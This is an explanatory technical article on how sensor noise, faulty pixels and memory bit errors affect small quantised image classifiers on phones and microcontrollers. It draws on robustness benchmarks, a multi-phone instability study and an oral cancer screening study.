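# Sensor noise and bit errors in small image classifiers on edge devices

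## How a small classifier turns a photograph into a label on a device

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird or the presence of a lesion. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of multiplications and additions whose constants come from training on labelled pictures. A lightweight classifier is small enough to run on an edge device, meaning the phone, camera or microcontroller that takes the picture, and usually has at most about 10 million constants. Bharadwaj, Shedsale and colleagues considered only networks with fewer than 7.5 million constants for a tool that screens smartphone photographs of the mouth (*Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening*, 2026). Their trained models take up 17 MB.

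Running the classifier locally gives a quick answer without a network connection and keeps private pictures on the device. The hardware is modest but varies widely. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, sort it into three tiers: small computers that draw 5 to 25 watts, chips that combine a processor with a neural-network accelerator and draw tens of milliwatts, and plain microcontrollers with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory.

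Sensor noise and bit flips can both make a small image classifier on an edge device mislabel a photograph. Sensor noise is random variation that the camera's sensor and electronics add across the whole image. A bit flip is a change in a binary digit, in memory or in a circuit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The two errors enter the computation at different points, which are easiest to find by following one photograph from the lens to the label.

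### From light to pixels

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements. During the exposure, each element collects charge in proportion to the light it receives, and a converter turns that charge into an integer, the raw pixel value. Each element sits under a coloured filter, so its raw value records only one colour. The filters are typically arranged in repeating blocks of one red, two green and one blue.

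The camera then processes the sensor's readings into a viewable picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the conventional order of steps. The camera first subtracts the black level, which is the sensor's reading in darkness. Demosaicing then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. Denoising reduces random variation, white balance scales the three colours so that grey surfaces look grey, and tone mapping and a gamma curve compress the brightness range for a display. The camera rounds each colour to 8 bits, a whole number from 0 to 255, and usually compresses the file as a JPEG. *FreqAdapt* (2026) adds a step before demosaicing to correct the values of faulty sensor elements.

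The order and settings of these steps differ between manufacturers, who tune them for the human eye. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, point out that this tuning often discards or distorts information in the raw values. Before a picture reaches the classifier, denoising also removes some of the noise, and demosaicing spreads some of the rest over neighbouring pixels.

The photograph is still too large for the network. The phones used to collect the oral-cancer data took photographs of 5 to 16 megapixels, but the network that Bharadwaj and colleagues chose accepts 256 by 256 pixels, so each pixel of the small image represents up to about 240 pixels of the original. Their software shrinks the photograph by interpolation, then subtracts a fixed average from each colour and divides by a fixed spread. The network receives a block of 256 × 256 × 3, or 196,608, numbers.

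### From pixels to a label

Most of the computation in a lightweight classifier happens in convolution layers. The first layer moves a small window, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the 27 numbers under the window (nine pixels in three colours) by 27 weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. The weights are learned numbers that the device stores and reuses for every image. The sum is an activation, an intermediate value that the device computes anew for each image. One set of 27 weights, called a filter, produces a grid of activations called a channel. A layer has many filters, so it produces many channels, which become the next layer's input.

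The network applies two simpler operations between convolutions, ReLU and pooling. ReLU replaces every negative activation with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A common variant, ReLU6, also caps values at 6. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear formula. Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each small patch with its largest value or its average.

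The last layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. *Benchmarking microcontrollers with ultra-low resolution images classification*, by Dabbous, Berta and colleagues, describes a very small network that sorts 30-by-30-pixel grey images of used electronic parts into capacitors, potentiometers and voltage regulators. It has two convolution layers, of 64 and 32 filters, and an accuracy of 99.63%. Suppose its scores for an image are 5.2 for capacitor, 4.5 for voltage regulator and 0.3 for potentiometer. The gap between the two highest scores, here 0.7, is the margin. An error that lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2 doesn't change the label, but if both shifts are 0.4, it does. Margins differ between images, so an error that changes one image's label may not change another's.

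### What makes a classifier lightweight

A current example is STResNet, a family of classifiers that Sah and Kumar designed at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics (*STResNet & STYOLO*, 2026). One member, STResNetMilli, has 3.0 million parameters (weights, plus a small number of biases). On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, its first choice is correct 70.0% of the time. On the STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in neural accelerator, it takes 18.3 milliseconds per image and uses 1.39 MB of working memory. ResNet-18, the older network the family is based on, scores 70.5% with 11.7 million parameters but does not fit in the chip's internal memory. Shrinking the network further lowers accuracy sharply, and the smallest member, with 0.62 million parameters, scores 48.8%. These accuracies are for versions that use 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), whereas the time and memory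 figures come from the chip.

The best-known way to save weights is the depthwise separable convolution, the main building block of Google's MobileNet family. An ordinary filter spans all the input channels at once. For a layer with 256 channels in, 256 channels out and a 3-by-3 window, that makes

3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights.

The separable version splits the convolution into two steps. The depthwise step applies a separate 3-by-3 filter to each input channel to detect spatial patterns, which takes 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position with 1-by-1 filters, which takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. The total is 67,840 weights, 8.7 times fewer than in the standard convolution.

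*Ultra-Lightweight Network for Ship-Radiated Sound Classification on Embedded Deployment* (2026) gives the counts for a window of side k as k² × C_in × C_out for the ordinary layer and C_in × (k² + C_out) for the separable one. The ratio of the first to the second is k² × C_out / (k² + C_out). With a 3-by-3 window, this ratio approaches 9 as the number of output channels grows, which is consistent with *RISC-V Based TinyML Accelerator for Depthwise Separable Convolutions in Edge AI* (2025), which reports a saving of roughly 8 to 9 times in arithmetic.

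Sah and Kumar avoid the depthwise step because many small accelerators run it inefficiently and it can lose accuracy at low precision. Instead, they reduce the number of channels before the 3-by-3 convolution. In STResNetMicro, three ordinary layers replace one layer of the size just counted: a 1-by-1 convolution from 256 channels to 72, a 3-by-3 convolution on those 72, and a 1-by-1 convolution back to 256. Together they have 18,432 + 46,656 + 18,432 = 83,520 weights, about one-seventh as many as the original layer.

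### Weights as 8-bit integers

The other large saving comes from quantisation, which stores weights or activations as short integers instead of FP32 numbers. An 8-bit integer (INT8) takes one byte, while an FP32 number takes four. Le and colleagues report that INT8 quantisation cuts MobileNetV2's storage from 13.6 MB to 3.4 MB and its working memory from 6.8 MB to 1.7 MB. The model is still too large to run on a typical microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory.

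The usual recipe goes back to Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. It relates a stored integer q to a real value r by

r = S(q − Z).

The scale, S, is the size of one step, and the zero point, Z, is the integer that represents exactly zero. An array of numbers shares one S and one Z, so these take up almost no memory. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets the rules for a widely used program that runs networks on devices. It fixes Z at 0 for weights, limits their integers to the range −127 to 127, and allows a separate scale for each output channel of a convolution.

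If the largest weight in a channel, ignoring sign, is 0.508, the quantisation range (the interval of real values that the integers can represent) runs from −0.508 to 0.508. The scale, or step size, is 0.508 / 127 = 0.004. A trained weight of 0.2983 divided by 0.004 gives 74.575, which rounds to 75. The device stores 75 in binary as 01001011, and a bit flip can change any of these eight digits. The stored integer represents a weight of 0.004 × 75 = 0.300, so the rounding error is 0.0017. For weights within the range, this error is never more than half a step, 0.002. A single outlying weight can widen the range and make the step coarser for every other weight in the channel.

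Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a zero point in the middle of the integer range would waste half the integers. For values between 0 and 6, a converter can set the zero point Z = −128 and the scale S = 6/255, or about 0.0235. An activation of 1.5 then becomes −64, which converts back to 1.506.

The device computes directly on the integers. The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit activation has a magnitude of at most 127 × 128 = 16,256, but a 3-by-3 filter over 256 channels adds 2,304 of these products, and the sum can reach about 37 million. The hardware therefore keeps the running total in a 32-bit accumulator. It adds a 32-bit integer bias, rescales the result, rounds it, and clamps it to limits within the 8-bit range. Setting the lower limit to the integer that represents zero applies ReLU in the same step.

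### Where the numbers sit

A microcontroller stores the weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power. It stores activations in SRAM, the fast working memory, where they last only until a later layer or the next image overwrites them. During the calculation, both pass through registers, which are tiny stores inside the arithmetic circuits. Le and colleagues report that moving data often takes more than 60% of the energy on ordinary processors. Many accelerators therefore arrange their multipliers in a grid. In one common design, each cell holds a weight in place while activations stream across and partial sums move down.

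A neural accelerator can greatly reduce the time and energy needed to classify an image. Dabbous and colleagues' electronic-parts classifier took 30 milliseconds and 6.9 millijoules per image on an STM32H7B3 microcontroller, which has no accelerator. On the MAX78000, which has one, it took 1.45 milliseconds and 0.013 millijoules.

An accelerator can also keep the weights in its own memory while the network runs. The MAX78000's accelerator has SRAM for up to 442 KB of weights and another 512 KB of data, according to Analog Devices, which makes the chip. A phone likewise loads weights from storage into main memory before using them. The working copy of a weight can therefore be damaged while the copy in flash is intact.

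Protection differs between these places. The common safeguard is an error correction code, a few extra bits stored with each word that let the hardware correct one flipped bit and detect two. STMicroelectronics' *How to use error correction code (ECC) management for internal memories protection* (2026) lists an always-on code for the internal flash of every chip series it covers. SRAM protection varies by chip. Some STM32H7 chips protect all of it, while on the STM32H7B3 the code covers only the caches and the small memories tied closely to the processor, not the main SRAM. For the STM32N6, the chip that runs STResNet, STMicroelectronics' *SRAM configuration controller (RAMCFG)* recommends five memory blocks for AI data, 2 MB in all, and none of them has error correction. Analog Devices' *MAX78000* product page lists error correction as an option for the microcontroller's SRAM.

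A memory's error-checking code checks a word when the processor reads it, so it cannot catch errors that arise later in registers or multipliers. On these devices, flash is usually the best-protected part, while activations, working copies of weights and the arithmetic often have no protection.

### Three places where an error can enter

An error can enter through the pixels, through the stored weights, or through the activations and the arithmetic that produces them. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) writes a faulty layer, before any ReLU, in a form that keeps the last two apart:

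y = (H + E)x + e.

Here x is the layer's input, H is the table of correct weights, E is the error in the stored weights, and e is the error in the arithmetic. If this is the first layer and the pixels are also wrong, the input becomes x + d, where d is the pixel error. A pixel error alone changes the output by Hd, and a weight error alone changes it by Ex.

Sensor noise corrupts the network's input but leaves the network intact. The noise changes with each photograph, although a defective sensor element will spoil the same spot again. A bit error in a stored weight changes the network itself, so the fault remains for every later image, even a perfect one, until something rewrites the weight. With a 3-by-3 window that moves one pixel at a time, a single wrong pixel enters at most nine of the sums that a first-layer filter computes, while a single wrong weight enters all of its filter's sums,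 about 65,000 for a 256-by-256 image. A flipped bit in a stored activation acts as a wrong input to the next layer and is gone once the device overwrites that memory.

A "bit error" can mean a changed pixel or a changed network parameter, so it is important to check which one a paper tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that their classifier is vulnerable to "impulse bit errors", which they simulated by forcing scattered pixels of the test photographs to black or white, as stuck pixels or transmission faults might. They left the weights alone, so their result doesn't show how the classifier handles errors in the stored weights. *AFarePart* (2025), which studies faults in accelerators, also names transmission noise as a cause, but there the noise flips bits in the network's stored parameters. A true bit flip can also change a pixel if it occurs in the memory that holds the photograph, though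 it won't necessarily turn the pixel black or white. In an 8-bit pixel, flipping the top bit shifts the brightness by 128, and flipping the bottom bit shifts it by 1.

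## Noise and faulty pixels in the image

Sensor noise changes almost every pixel of a photograph slightly, while a stuck sensor element or a damaged raw file changes a few pixels by a lot. Tests usually imitate sensor noise by adding random numbers to every pixel, and imitate the larger errors with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white.

### Noise from light and electronics

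Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A sensor element that collects 100 electrons on average may collect 93 in one exposure and 108 in the next. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average count, here 10. Engineers call this variation photon noise or shot noise. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) notes that even a perfect sensor could not avoid it.

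The circuits that read out the charge add read noise, which does not depend on the light. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) gives the usual combined model. The raw value of a pixel is Y = αP + N, where P is a Poisson count with mean x, α is a scaling factor that depends on the sensor and its amplifier, and N is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. The variance is then

Var(Y) = α²x + σ².

As light dims, noise becomes a larger fraction of the signal because the signal falls faster than the noise. If α is 1 and the read noise is 3 electrons, an element that collects 10,000 electrons has a noise standard deviation of 100 electrons, or 1% of its signal. At 100 electrons the standard deviation is 10.4, or about 10%, and at 10 electrons it is 4.4, or 44%.

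Raising the camera's ISO setting amplifies the signal without collecting more photons. *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) splits the signal-independent noise into a part that enters before the amplifier and a part that enters afterwards, at the converter. High gain lifts a faint signal above the converter's noise, but it also amplifies the photon noise and the read noise that entered before the amplifier.

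Real sensors depart from this model. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) lists further noise sources, including dark current (charge that builds up without light) and fixed-pattern noise, which repeats from one photograph to the next. Measurements in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* show that read noise has long tails, so large errors occur more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. The paper's model also includes row noise, an error shared by all pixels in a row, which appears as a stripe.

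### What the camera and the resizing do to the noise

Many tests add Gaussian noise of one fixed strength to the finished image. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), a study of person detection in low light, contrasts this fixed-strength noise with the noise in raw images, which depends on the signal.

The shortcut of treating noise strength as constant is reasonable after gamma correction, wherever photon noise dominates. A typical gamma curve raises brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2, which is close to a square root. Before the curve is applied, photon noise is ten times stronger at full brightness than at 1% brightness. Afterward, the two noise levels differ by a factor of only about 1.2.

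The shortcut describes deep shadows poorly, because read noise dominates there and the steep end of the gamma curve magnifies it. At 1% brightness, the curve stretches a small error about 8.5 times as much as at 50%. The shortcut also treats each pixel's error as independent, but demosaicing, denoising and JPEG compression leave the noise in patches, which are harder to remove by later averaging.

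A more faithful test starts from raw data. *Making the Discrete Continuous* converts raw values back to electron counts, reduces the flow of photons, and converts the result to pixel values again. *Rawgment* (2022), a method for training recognition networks, accounts for the noise already in a real photograph, since ignoring it would make the simulated picture too noisy. With photon noise alone, dividing a count of 1,000 electrons by ten gives 100 but reduces the variance from 1,000 to 10. A true exposure of 100 electrons has a variance of 100, so the simulation has to add only the missing 90.

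Resizing can remove much of the noise if it averages neighboring pixels, because averaging n independent errors divides their standard deviation by √n. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculate that shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels a side, with proper smoothing, leaves about 34% of the noise variance in each pixel. Averaging 240 pixels of a phone photograph into one would cut the standard deviation by a factor of about 15. But some software uses plain bicubic interpolation, which reads only the 16 pixels around each sampling point however much the image shrinks, so most of the noise can survive.

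### How pixel errors add up to a wrong label

If each of the 27 numbers under a first-layer filter has an independent error with standard deviation s, some errors push the filter's sum up and others push it down. The error in the sum has standard deviation

s × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₇²).

With 27 weights of size 0.1 and s = 0.02, that comes to 0.010. If every error were 0.02 and pushed in the same direction, the total would be 0.054, about five times as much.

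The filter determines how well the errors cancel relative to the signal. Averaging nine pixels of one colour cuts the noise to a third and leaves a flat area unchanged. A simple edge detector that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour removes the flat area and makes the noise 1.4 times stronger. For smooth first-layer filters, Kim and colleagues proved that the noise variance falls with the square of the filter's width, so doubling the width cuts the variance to a quarter.

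ReLU and max pooling can turn random errors into a steady bias. When an activation's correct value is zero and its noise has standard deviation s, ReLU removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average output is 0.4s. Max pooling over four equal activations picks the one with the largest error, which is about 1.03s too high on average. Average pooling over the same four adds no bias and halves the noise's standard deviation. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling near the input of ResNet-50, accuracy on noisy test pictures rose from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft types, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for bird species.

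The label changes once the accumulated error exceeds the margin. Small pixel errors shift the margin by a roughly Gaussian amount whose standard deviation is proportional to s. If an image has a margin of 0.7 and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.35, the classifier picks the runner-up class in about 2% of exposures. Doubling the noise raises this to 16%. Accuracy can therefore fall slowly at first as noise increases, then quickly.

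In this approximation, the damage depends only on the mean squared error of the pixels, so many small errors do as much damage as a few large ones with the same mean square. The approximation breaks down for large errors, because a single pixel forced to white can switch on a ReLU or determine the output of a max-pooling patch. Impulse noise may therefore do more or less damage than the approximation predicts.

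### The ImageNet-C test

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of classifiers on damaged images. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. The noise types are Gaussian noise, shot noise (which depends on brightness) and impulse noise in colour. The other kinds of damage include blur, weather and JPEG compression.

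The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate of the tested network for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)],

usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet itself scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. AlexNet's average error rates are 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 89.4% for shot noise and 92.3% for impulse noise, so a score of 100 on the noise tests is a very poor result.

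Small networks did badly in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 tests. SqueezeNet, designed to have few weights, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean pictures but mislabelled about 95% of pictures with Gaussian noise, a score of 107. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried CondenseNet, which saves weights by pruning, because they thought simpler models might generalise better. It was slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy, and a smaller version was even less robust.

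The test is a limited guide to how a network will perform with a real camera. It adds noise to finished images, whereas real sensor noise goes through the camera's image processing. Noise also counts for only a fifth of the mCE, so a network can have a good score and still be weak on noise. A paper that reports only the mCE therefore doesn't show how well its network handles sensor noise.

### Small and 8-bit networks on noisy pictures

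Networks with nearly the same accuracy on clean images can differ widely on noisy ones. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested classifiers of handwritten Tamil characters with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 30. Accuracy fell from 97.77% to 84.69% for EfficientNet, a family whose smaller members suit phones, but only from 97.82% to 97.81% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Every architecture had low accuracy under impulse noise. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, EfficientNet was also the weakest of four networks, including MobileNet. Its accuracy dropped to 51% at the strongest Gaussian noise and to 63% at the worst salt-and-pepper setting. Which type of noise does more harm depends on its strength. Gaussian noise did more in the malaria study, but its standard deviation there was 0.5, half the full brightness range if the pixels run from 0 to 1.

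Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet, with and without Gaussian noise. The smallest vision transformer they list, ViT-Tiny, fell from 75.46% to 40.34% on 224×224-pixel images when noise was added. A transformer combines information from distant parts of the image, whereas a convolution looks only at a small window. A version of ViT-Tiny for 384×384-pixel images was more accurate on clean images, at 78.42%, but fell to 30.50% with noise. For a device in poor light, the smaller input needs less computation and is more robust.

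Quantisation to 8 bits makes much less difference. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, trained quantised versions of four networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C. MobileNetV2 averaged 33.19% over the 15 corruptions in FP32, and 32.40% or 32.06% with 8 bits, depending on the training method. They broke down the results by noise type for ResNet-18. With a training method called DoReFa, the accuracies were:

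| Pictures | FP32 | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.06% | 71.51% | 70.60% | 62.31% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.88% | 25.68% | 25.23% | 15.38% |
| Shot noise | 23.86% | 22.89% | 22.78% | 13.55% |
| Impulse noise | 19.76% | 17.88% | 16.94% | 9.26% |

Using 8-bit numbers causes almost no loss of accuracy under Gaussian noise and a loss of about two points under impulse noise. This is plausible because the noise in these tests is much larger than the rounding error of an 8-bit number. At 2 bits, the network is much less accurate in every test.

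More recently, in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025), Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues converted MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to INT8 with Google's LiteRT and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the same 15 corruptions to tiny pictures in 10 or 100 classes. Their mCE uses each network's own uncompressed version as the baseline, so 100 means no change and the numbers are not comparable with the AlexNet-based ones. Simple conversion to INT8 raised the average mCE to 105.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 109.0 on CIFAR-100-C. Errors on clean pictures also rose, by about 7% and 15%, so errors on corrupted pictures rose no more, in proportion, than errors on clean ones.

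In Da Silva and colleagues' tests of MobileNetV2, the training recipe evidently mattered more than the 8-bit number format. Their worst result for the model on CIFAR-100-C was a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 130.1, after quantisation-aware training (training that simulates the rounding) and conversion to INT8. When they added pruning to the same kind of training before the conversion, the model reached an mCE of 78.3 on CIFAR-10-C, well below its baseline.

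Tests on other tasks disagree about whether noise harms INT8 networks more than FP32 ones. In *CrowdCC* (2026), which covers 26 networks that count people in crowds, Gaussian noise raised counting error by 49% in FP32 and 51% in INT8 on one dataset, and by 183% and 182% on another. Fixed-pattern noise, a closer match to a real sensor fault, gave similarly small differences. But *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) reports that INT8 versions of YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects, lost relatively more accuracy under Gaussian noise than FP32 versions. The INT8 versions used fixed quantisation ranges set from sample pictures. Noise might push activations beyond ranges chosen on clean pictures, but including degraded pictures in the sample made little difference for most model sizes. The cause is unclear, and an INT8 classifier needs its own noise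 test.

The risk grows below 8 bits. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of DeiT-small, a transformer, in 4 bits. The model lost 0.9 points on clean pictures and about 4 points on each of the three ImageNet-C noises at the highest severity. ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points on impulse noise, but its file shrank only from 97.8 MB to 91.0 MB, so most of its weights can't have been in 4-bit form. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how 4-bit convolutions handle noise.

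### The same scenes on five phones

All of these tests add artificial noise to stored pictures. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, used real cameras instead. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from several angles, producing 68,125 photographs. They classified all the photographs with the same MobileNetV2, keeping its weights fixed.

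Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the pictures, the network labeled at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. It was much lower between repeated photographs with the same phone, but the network still labeled two shots of a water bottle, taken about a second apart on an untouched Samsung phone, as "water bottle" and "bubble". For most of the unstable pictures, the network's confidence was low whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if small pixel differences were changing close decisions.

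They then separated the causes:

- Saving the same raw photographs at three JPEG qualities changed accuracy by at most half a point but gave an instability of 7.6%. Four different file formats gave 9.66%.
- Converting the raw photographs with two different programs, as a stand-in for different phones' image processing, gave 14.11%.
- Running the network on five phones with identical files gave 0.64%. The phones decoded JPEG files slightly differently, and with the PNG format the instability disappeared.

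The experiment suggests that differences in processing can change as many labels as the choice of phone. A classifier that passes a noise test on pictures from one camera may still behave differently on pictures from another. However, the experiment did not isolate sensor noise, and it used photographs of a screen, which differ slightly from photographs of objects.

### The oral cancer study

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the noise test most directly relevant to a lightweight classifier for phones. Their network, MobileViTv2, has 4.9 million parameters and combines convolutions with transformer layers. Their dataset contains 29,574 photographs of mouths that health workers in India took with many phone models between 2011 and 2023. The network classifies each photograph as suspicious, meaning that the person needs a referral, or non-suspicious.

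The noise test used the best trained model. On clean photographs, this model flagged 87.4% of suspicious cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 86.5% of non-suspicious ones (its specificity). The averages over repeated training runs were 83.2% and 86.0%. The test added three kinds of noise to the photographs before resizing: Gaussian noise to simulate low light, stripes to simulate read-out faults, and salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise to simulate faulty pixels.

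| Noise | Intensity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Gaussian | 15% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian | 20% | 68.8% | 86.4% |
| Gaussian | 25% | 58.4% | 89.5% |
| Stripes | 2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Stripes | 5% | 64.6% | 85.8% |
| Stripes | 7% | 51.7% | 88.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 2% | 68.5% | 88.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 5% | 25.9% | 96.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 7% | 5.1% | 99.3% |

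Specificity rises only because the noise hides the lesions, so the network labels nearly every photograph non-suspicious. That label is correct for most of the test set, which has 977 suspicious and 4,938 non-suspicious photographs. At 7% salt-and-pepper noise, the network would miss about 927 of the suspicious ones, compared with 123 on clean photographs, but its overall accuracy would fall only from 86.6% to 83.7%. Anyone monitoring accuracy alone could therefore overlook this failure in a cancer screening tool.

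Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the network is robust to sensor noise but vulnerable to pixel errors, which they call impulse bit errors. "Robust" is too strong a word, because at 20% Gaussian noise the share of missed cases rises from 12.6% to 31.2%, and a missed case is the more serious mistake in screening.

The percentages for salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise can't be compared directly. For salt-and-pepper noise, 5% presumably means that 5% of the pixels turn black or white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel then changes by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125. The paper does not define the Gaussian percentages. If 20% means a standard deviation of 0.20 on the same scale, the mean squared error is 0.20² = 0.04, about three times as large. On this reading, the network withstood the larger error much better, so the amount of error cannot explain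 why salt-and-pepper noise was more harmful.

The answer changes if the 20 is a standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 255. It then corresponds to 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean squared error is 0.006. Salt-and-pepper noise would have twice the total error of Gaussian noise, so its greater harm would be less surprising. The calculation also holds only for mid-tones. For pixels that are already black or white, software clips half of the Gaussian noise, so the type of noise with the larger error can change.

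If the first reading is right, something about isolated large errors must hurt this network. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that impulse noise adds high-frequency disturbances, which resizing spreads over edges and textures. This can't fully explain the harm, since independent Gaussian errors with the same mean squared error contain just as much high-frequency disturbance. The size of the individual errors is a more likely cause, because large jumps can drive ReLU-like steps far outside their usual range. Training may also have contributed, since field photographs contain plenty of sensor noise but few black and white specks.

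Resizing probably made both results worse. If the software had averaged all the original pixels behind each pixel of the smaller image, 5% salt-and-pepper noise in a full-size phone photograph would have left random errors of only two or three grey levels out of 255 and slightly reduced the contrast. Such small changes seem unlikely to have cut sensitivity to 25.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used bicubic interpolation and mention no smoothing filter, so much of the noise may have survived the resizing.

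The impulse test also damages images far more than normal use does. At 5% noise, 250,000 pixels in a 5-megapixel photograph would turn black or white. A transmission error in a JPEG file would look different, because one wrong bit in compressed data tends to spoil a whole block or strip. The results show how the network fails under extreme damage, but they are little help in estimating how often a phone's user would encounter such a failure.

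### Cleaning the picture

The easiest remedy may be to average neighboring pixels when shrinking the photograph. This needs no new network and works on both sensor noise and scattered faulty pixels, although it does less for stripes, whose errors line up. Nobody has tested it on the oral cancer model.

Median filtering treats impulse noise more directly. It replaces each pixel with the median of the nine values in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, so a lone black or white pixel has no influence. In a mid-grey area with 7% salt-and-pepper noise, a filtered pixel is black or white only if at least five of the nine pixels are black or at least five are white, which happens for about one pixel in 85,000. The filter also removes stripes one pixel wide, because they cover only three of the nine positions, but a stripe two pixels wide can cover six and survive.

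The median filter has to run before resizing, because interpolation spreads each faulty pixel into its neighbours. A standard method needs 19 compare-and-swap steps per value, or about 285 million for a 5-megapixel colour photograph. A phone can do that easily, but the delay would be noticeable on a plain microcontroller. The filter also erases real details one pixel wide. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose median filtering and stripe removal as future work, so the effect of these steps on this network's sensitivity is unknown.

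Stuck sensor elements are easier to correct because they stay in the same place. Before demosaicing, a camera can look them up in a stored list and replace each value with an average of nearby elements of the same colour, a step known as hot-pixel correction. A fixed list can't catch transmission errors, which appear in different places each time.

General denoising is riskier. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and set its strength from an estimate of the noise in each picture. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter removed fine details even from pictures without noise, and that this outweighed the gain on noisy ones. This is a reason to denoise on a device only when the picture is clearly noisy, and to test the filter and classifier together on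 clean photographs too.

### Training with noise

Training on noisy pictures adds nothing to the time or memory that the device needs. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 with a method called stability training, which shows the network each picture together with an altered copy. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L₀ + αLₛ,

where L₀ penalises wrong labels on the original, Lₛ penalises any difference between the network's responses to the two copies, and α (unrelated to the sensor's scaling factor) sets the balance. In one version Lₛ compares the activations just before the last layer. In the other it compares the predicted probabilities.

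With the first version, instability between an iPhone and a Samsung phone was 7.22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.12% when the copies had either Gaussian noise or random changes of colour, contrast and compression. Using the iPhone's own photographs as the copies lowered it to 3.91%, and using only ten iPhone photographs per class gave 4.22%. With the second version, random distortions did best, at 4.52%. Accuracy also rose slightly. Collecting a few real photographs from a new phone seems worthwhile, but synthetic changes still give much of the benefit where that isn't possible.

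Hendrycks and Dietterich got the opposite result. They applied stability training to ResNet-50 with uniform noise at several strengths, and every version had a worse mCE than the original. Robustness to other kinds of noise did not improve either. The two experiments measured different things. Cidon and colleagues checked whether two phones agreed on five object classes in the same setting where the training photographs were taken, while ImageNet-C tests 1,000 classes under corruptions that the network has never seen. Noise training seems to work best when the training noise resembles the device's noise, which is a good reason to simulate that noise from raw data.

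Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tried a much smaller change. They froze their 4-bit networks and trained a small correction to the last layer on clean pictures, adding less than 1% to the number of parameters. For DeiT-small, the correction recovered at most 0.42 points of the roughly 4 lost on noisy pictures. ResNet-50 gained 7.37 points on impulse noise but had lost only 0.15 points to quantisation, so the correction must have done more than repair rounding errors.

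Discarding noisy training photographs is probably a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave less weight to training photographs with poor automatic quality scores. MobileViTv2's average sensitivity on the ordinary test photographs fell from 75.5% to about 70%, while its specificity rose by two or three percentage points. They suspect that many of the noisy photographs still showed the lesions clearly enough to learn from.

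## Where bit errors in edge hardware come from and how often they occur

The number of wrong bits in a device's memory depends almost entirely on their cause. A particle from a cosmic ray typically flips one bit, and years can pass before the next flip. A memory run at too low a voltage can have hundreds of thousands of wrong bits at once.

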